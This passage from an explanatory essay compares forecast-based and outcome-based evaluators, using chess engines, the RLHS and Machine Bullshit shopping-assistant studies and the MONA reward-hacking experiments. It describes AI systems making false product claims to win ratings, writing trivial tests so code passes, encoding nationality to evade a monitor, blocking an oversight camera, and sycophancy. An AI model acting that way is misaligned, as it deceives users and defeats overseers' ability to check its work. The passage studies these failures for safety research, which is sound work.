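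|---|---|---|---|
| Searching engine | 50% / 10% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 10% |
| Trained scorer | 50% / 10% | 50% / 10% | 0% / 10% |

Once someone has programmed the rule into the engine, its search counts the stalemate as a loss, and the engine immediately chooses a move that continues the game. The trained scorer keeps forcing stalemate and losing until someone produces new scores under the new rule and retrains it on them. The state-value version falls in between. If a new rule changed how a piece moves, its program could set up the next position correctly, but the network would still value that position by the old rules.

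Even the engine would adapt only partly, because Stockfish uses a small trained network to value the positions where its search stops, and those values would still reflect the old rule. A new objective may also require new code. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) includes tests on the chess variant Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish could not be used for Horde, so the paper uses Fairy-Stockfish, a version with the rules of such variants built in.

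Mészáros and colleagues ran the closest real test of a changed rule. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's choices in ordinary chess, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of the engine. It came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and last in Horde. In Horde, it still made legal moves about 96% of the time and won 31 of its 250 games as White. As Black, it won 45 of 250 according to the paper's table (the text gives 76, which is the total for both colours). The researchers observe that it kept capturing pieces, which happens to serve Black's new goal. Old scores can remain useful under a new rule when the old and new goals favour similar moves, but the network had no means of detecting that the goal had changed.

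### A judge trained on past plans

A language model that judges plans could learn in a similar way, as Wen and colleagues' forecaster did from published research results. For example, developers could train one on records from thousands of clinics, with each record describing the clinic, its plan to reduce missed appointments and the measured result. If the judge learns to give higher scores to plans that work, choosing plans by score selects for fewer missed appointments.

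How quickly the judge responds to a change depends on the records. If they included clinics with many out-of-date phone numbers, the judge could have learned that text-message reminders fail there. It would then lower the score as soon as a clinic's description mentioned the problem, just as the chess network responds to an extra bishop. But if phone companies everywhere started blocking automated messages, which never happened in the records, the change would be like a new rule of chess. A language model might still take it into account, because it has read about phones and spam filters elsewhere, but training on the records would not have taught it to.

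Retraining may also take a long time to change the judge's choices. Suppose the records contain 900 reminder plans, of which 60% worked, and that letters work 30% of the time. After the blocking starts, reminders work only 10% of the time. If the developers keep all the old records and weight them equally, the average for reminders drops to 30% only after 1,350 more reminder plans:

(0.6 × 900 + 0.1 × 1,350) / (900 + 1,350) = 0.30

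Discarding the old records would speed this up but leave fewer examples to learn from. The records also cover only plans that someone carried out. If letters became more effective while the judge kept choosing reminders, no new record would show the improvement. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this problem because Stockfish scored every legal move, including moves no sensible player would make.

### Whether the judge only matches patterns

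A sceptic could reply that such a judge only recognises plans that resemble past successes. On this view it is still a description evaluator, and its scores reflect outcomes only because of a coincidence in the training data, so they will stop doing so when a plan or situation is unfamiliar.

The chess results partly support this. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played Chess960 against other programs. Its scores are also unreliable for kinds of input it didn't train on. Stockfish gives no values for illegal moves, so the action-value network never trained on any, and the program has it score only legal moves. When the researchers tested the network without this restriction, its top-scored move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. A proposer free to write any plan could likewise find unfamiliar plans that the judge overrates,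 as Turner feared for graders in general.

A network can match patterns and still select for outcomes. A pattern such as "this move leaves the queen undefended" describes a consequence of the move, and a player who recognises enough such patterns will win games. The network did so in positions it had never seen. Ruoss and colleagues therefore regard large transformers as able to approximate algorithms, not as "mere" pattern recognisers. Under either description, changing the consequences of a move on the board changes the network's choice.

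The objection is stronger for plans than for chess because the training data differ. Stockfish scored different moves from the same position, so any real difference between their scores came from the moves. Clinics choose their own plans, so a difference in results may come from the clinics. Suppose well-run clinics succeed 70% of the time and badly run ones 30%, whatever plan they use, and that well-run clinics write 80% of the polished plans and 20% of the rough ones. Polished plans then succeed in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of cases and rough ones in 38%. A judge trained only on the texts and results would correctly learn that polish predicts success, even though polishing a plan would not prevent any missed appointments.

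Such a judge would score well on held-out records and still be useless for choosing a plan for a particular clinic. Developers could expose the fault by rewording a plan without changing its steps, because the score would change. They could also prevent it by assigning plans to clinics at random before recording the results, much as *The Ideation–Execution Gap* did with research ideas. Well-run clinics would then be as likely to receive a rough plan as a polished one, so rewarding polish would no longer improve the judge's accuracy.

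## Two training experiments in which the evaluator judges before the outcome is known

An evaluator's scores can train the proposer as well as choose among its plans. Training makes any weakness in the evaluator matter more, because the proposer gradually learns to write whatever the weakness rewards. Two papers from January 2025 studied evaluators that judge before anyone knows the outcome, and their results seem to support opposite recommendations. In one, a shopping assistant learned to mislead customers unless its raters saw a simulated outcome first. In the other, agents learned to cheat when they were trained on later results, but not when they were trained on an overseer's forecasts instead.

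### Rating advice before the product arrives

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that these judgments are often forecasts. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't used the product yet, so she is rating how well she expects the purchase to turn out. Her expectation depends on her beliefs about the product, many of which came from the assistant.

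In simplified notation, let c be the conversation and s the facts about the products. V(s, c) is how well the customer will do if the facts are s and she acts on the conversation. Her rating at the end of the chat reflects

immediate rating = Σ_s b(s | c) × V(s, c)

where b is her belief about the facts after the chat. Liang and colleagues replace b with a probability P that doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote:

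hindsight rating = Σ_s P(s) × V(s, c)

The conversation still appears in V because good advice should change what she buys, though it should not change the estimate of whether a particular television has 8K resolution.

Suppose she insists on 8K and none of the televisions has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0 and an unsuitable purchase is worth −1.

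| Assistant's answer | What she does | Value she expects | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| "The cheapest one has 8K" (false) | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Training on the third column makes the false answer more common, and training on the last column makes it rarer.

Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its result, and the rater judges the assistant after seeing that result. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Training the assistant on real customers' bad purchases would be slow and unfair to the customers. The facts in the simulation can even come from the assistant's own world model, provided its prompt leaves out the conversation.

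Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model then don't harm honesty, because the assistant can't cause them. But the assistant can still learn to exploit an error that is always there. If the simulation reported every refrigerator as quiet, an assistant that recommended noisy ones would never lose marks for the noise. This is the same problem as the diamond planner's mirrors, except that here the assistant can't increase the error through its wording.

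The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a comparison between two assistants can be off if the rater sees accurate results for N steps and nothing afterwards:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but no larger than 0.05 after 50. Detecting harm that appears years after the advice was given would require a very long simulation.

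### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. There were always three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the full list, while the customer saw at most the prices and had one absolute requirement. The real utility of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Leaving without buying scored 0 and an unsuitable purchase scored −1, as in the example.

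In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the rater and the world model in place of people, and it generated 10,000 comparisons per task. The assistants were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers used several training methods, including PPO, which scores new answers as the assistant generates them, and DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the stored comparisons. In the "partial hindsight" condition, the simulated customer found out about only the item it had bought.

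| Llama-2-7B in the shop | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight raised their utility to 0.18, which is positive but still low. When the assistant's own small model ran the simulation instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12.

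Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each went through one of ten imaginary shopping trips. The participants rated the assistant right after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, rated the assistant again and could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
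|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people liked the two assistants equally well. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, end-of-chat ratings did not correlate significantly with real utility, so a company that collected only those ratings would have seen no sign of the problem. The study was small in that all 200 people shared ten scenarios and read replies that the models had generated in advance.

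### How often the assistant made false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, measured the false claims directly. The team tested the RLHF-trained models from the first paper on three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The versions varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest option, specifically whether the feature the customer wanted was present, unspecified or absent.

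| Replies claiming that the feature is present | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The experiment resembles the check for outcome-directedness. Before RLHF, the share of positive claims was 75.7 percentage points higher when the feature was present than when it was absent. After RLHF, the difference was 29.9 points.

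The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These changed less than its claims did, so the assistant hadn't simply become confused about the products. *Machine Bullshit* takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth, which is a fair description of the results in the last column.

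The evidence that hindsight reduces false claims is less direct. *RLHS* gives sample conversations in which the hindsight-trained assistant correctly reports that a feature is missing or unspecified. It also reports tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of hallucination tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

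In one sample conversation, the assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher to a customer who wanted adjustable racks, and wrongly called it the only suitable option. Another suitable one cost $770, so the customer's real utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81. A rater needs to know the alternatives as well as the outcome, but partial hindsight revealed nothing about the other dishwashers, so the customer would have had no complaint after the purchase.

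### Training each step on its own

The second paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), studies *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not have wanted. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless and raises the reward only because of a later one. A person who checks each action may never notice the hack.

An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning chooses its action a at step t to maximise the reward for that step plus the rewards it expects later:

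ordinary objective = r(s_t, a) + E[γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …]

The second term makes the agent plan. If blocking a camera now leads to a large reward in ten steps, training strengthens the habit of blocking the camera. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes that term and adds an overseer's forecast:

MONA objective = r(s_t, a) + A(s_t, a)

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It must not use observations of what the action led to. The researchers split each recorded attempt into single steps and train on each step separately, so a reward at one step can't reinforce an earlier action. The agent still receives the immediate reward r.

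Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the second step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A judge gives a reward of up to 0.10 for the tests but checks only that each one is correct.

| | Step 1 reward | Step 2 reward | Ordinary objective at step 1 (γ = 1) | MONA objective at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
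| Trivial tests | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA removes that incentive but doesn't reward thoroughness, since this judge doesn't reward it. An overseer who wanted thorough tests would have to include thoroughness in A.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 training steps, the agent with the ordinary objective was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to write a function that sorts a list, its tests used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent received more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests the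 researchers had kept back.

In the second environment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

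The ordinary agent scored above that limit because it had learned to pass on information about nationality in a form the monitor almost never detected. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's stayed close to the best score possible without using nationality. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The overseer's score therefore contributed little here. The results depended mainly on whether the reward for the decision was also used to train the agent to write the summary.

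The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the game as soon as it saw a box go in. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one box. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released result files and found that, with neural-network agents, the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never did it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. MONA also retrained an agent that began by blocking the camera every time.

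### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the reward its designers measure, because it doesn't optimise the total. In these experiments the lost reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. In other tasks the lost reward would come from good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder. An overseer with their judgement would have given it a low score, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it.

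The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if A is the value that the expert would get by taking over after the action. The agent can do better because it chooses the best next step by the expert's standard, which the expert may not always do. In January 2025, Farquhar's team thought MONA probably wasn't worth using for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose cheating nobody can reliably detect.

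MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, such as a program that looks up the expected test answers instead of computing them. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks but make the agent depend more on the overseer's forecasts.

### Each method on the other's task

*RLHS* treats the evaluator's foresight as the source of the problem, while *MONA* relies on it for protection. Both can be right, as the example of the clinic that wants fewer missed appointments shows. Suppose a language model writes the plans and is trained on the manager's ratings. If she rates each plan when she reads it, the model may learn to write that reminders will reach every patient, even when the phone numbers are out of date. If she waits a year and rates the plan by the share of missed appointments, the model may learn to remove patients from the list through a series of steps that each look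 like routine administration.

A likely explanation is that the two papers study different ways for the trained system to exploit its reward. In the shop, the rater's forecast depends on information from the assistant, so a false statement raises the rating immediately. In *MONA*, the agent gains by setting up a reward that arrives later. Applying each method to the other paper's task would test this explanation.

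MONA would not help in the shop example. If A is the customer's rating at the end of the chat, the false claim about the television still scores 1 and the honest answer 0, because the assistant needs no later step to benefit from the lie. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their formal analysis shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a person *think* that an action will turn out well.

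Farquhar and colleagues came close to running the opposite test on the loan task, with an evaluator that judges after the outcome is known. They had a frozen language model make a loan decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval score, so the score depended on what actually followed from the summary. The agent again learned to cheat, writing summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

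A better forecast could have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how much reward the agent will earn. The traders might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest method rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. The least safe lets everything play out in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods that simulate the outcome, as *RLHS* does, fall between these two.

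The explanation fits both tests but omits the quality of the outcome measure. The shop's measure was exactly what the customer wanted, a suitable product at a low price, whereas the loan office's measure rewarded discrimination. This is partly why hindsight helped in the shop and did harm in the loan office. Farquhar and colleagues discuss *RLHS* but prefer to keep foresight and deal with one-step deception by other means, such as giving the overseer better tools. That is reasonable if outcome measures for future systems are more like the loan labels than the shop's measure.

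However, their experiments hardly tested how well foresight withstands deception. In the camera environment, the approval came from a table of values computed in advance, which no action could influence. In the other two environments, it came from a fixed language model that checked for one or two specific faults. No agent could try to persuade a human overseer that a bad step was good.

*RLHS* has a corresponding gap. Liang and colleagues compared immediate ratings with ratings made with partial and full hindsight, but not with those of a well-informed rater who judges in advance. A rater with hindsight judges later, but also knows something the assistant did not supply, namely whether the product meets the requirement. A rater who read the specification sheet before the purchase would know this too, and could catch the same false claim without any real or simulated outcome. The results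 are therefore good evidence for giving raters independent information, and weaker evidence that raters have to wait for the outcome.

### Later work

Heath tested how MONA performs when the overseer is a learned model instead of a perfect table. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves in the camera environment, one to predict the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the other to predict the probability that it would cheat. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities, which makes this overseer a direct value scorer. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

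That run is weak evidence for the safety of learned approval. Heath's pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His confirmation of the original result is also limited, because the headline rates come from Farquhar and colleagues' released files, not from a new full-length training run.

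Farquhar and colleagues raise some criticisms of MONA in their own paper. Training on single steps removes a reason to learn long-term cheating, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't cheat. A language model may bring habits or aims from its earlier training, and they cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically might still learn to plan ahead internally. They also prove that looking further ahead does not always earn more reward, so the length of the horizon is only a rough control on what the agent can achieve.

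A problem similar to the one in *RLHS* has occurred in a real product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model extremely sycophantic, as an example of how over-optimising for human preferences can go wrong. When a user wrote that he felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. The example doesn't show that the raters had been forecasting outcomes, and a user may enjoy flattery without expecting anything from it.

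*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) instead uses feedback from real consequences. A "teacher" version of an agent reassesses each recorded action after seeing what it led to. Training then moves the ordinary agent, which acts without knowing the outcome, towards the teacher's choices. Using real outcomes avoids the errors of simulated ones. But it makes training depend on outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues' warning would apply wherever an agent can influence what the teacher sees.

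### What the trained system learns to pursue

When training uses an evaluator's forecasts of consequences and never the real consequences, it strengthens the system's tendency to produce whatever leads the evaluator to forecast good ones. Unlike Turner's grader-optimizer, the system doesn't have to want high ratings for this to happen.

In the best case, the agent's behaviour is hard to distinguish from pursuing the outcome itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the true value of each action, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards, an agent trained only on single steps will behave as well as the best possible long-term planner. The overseer supplies all the foresight. As with the chess network, a change in the rules would affect the agent's choices only after retraining. Research reviewers who scored proposals before the experiments did not forecast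 results this accurately, and a system trained on their scores would have reproduced their optimism.

The shop is close to the worst case, because the system in training supplied much of what the forecast depended on. The assistant's claims became less sensitive to the facts about the products. The ratings still depended on more than the text, since a false claim earned a high rating only if the customer believed it. If customers began to check claims against independent reviews, false claims would earn lower ratings, and the same training would produce a more honest assistant with the same products and instructions. This training selects for a state of the world in which the customer expects to be pleased with her purchase.
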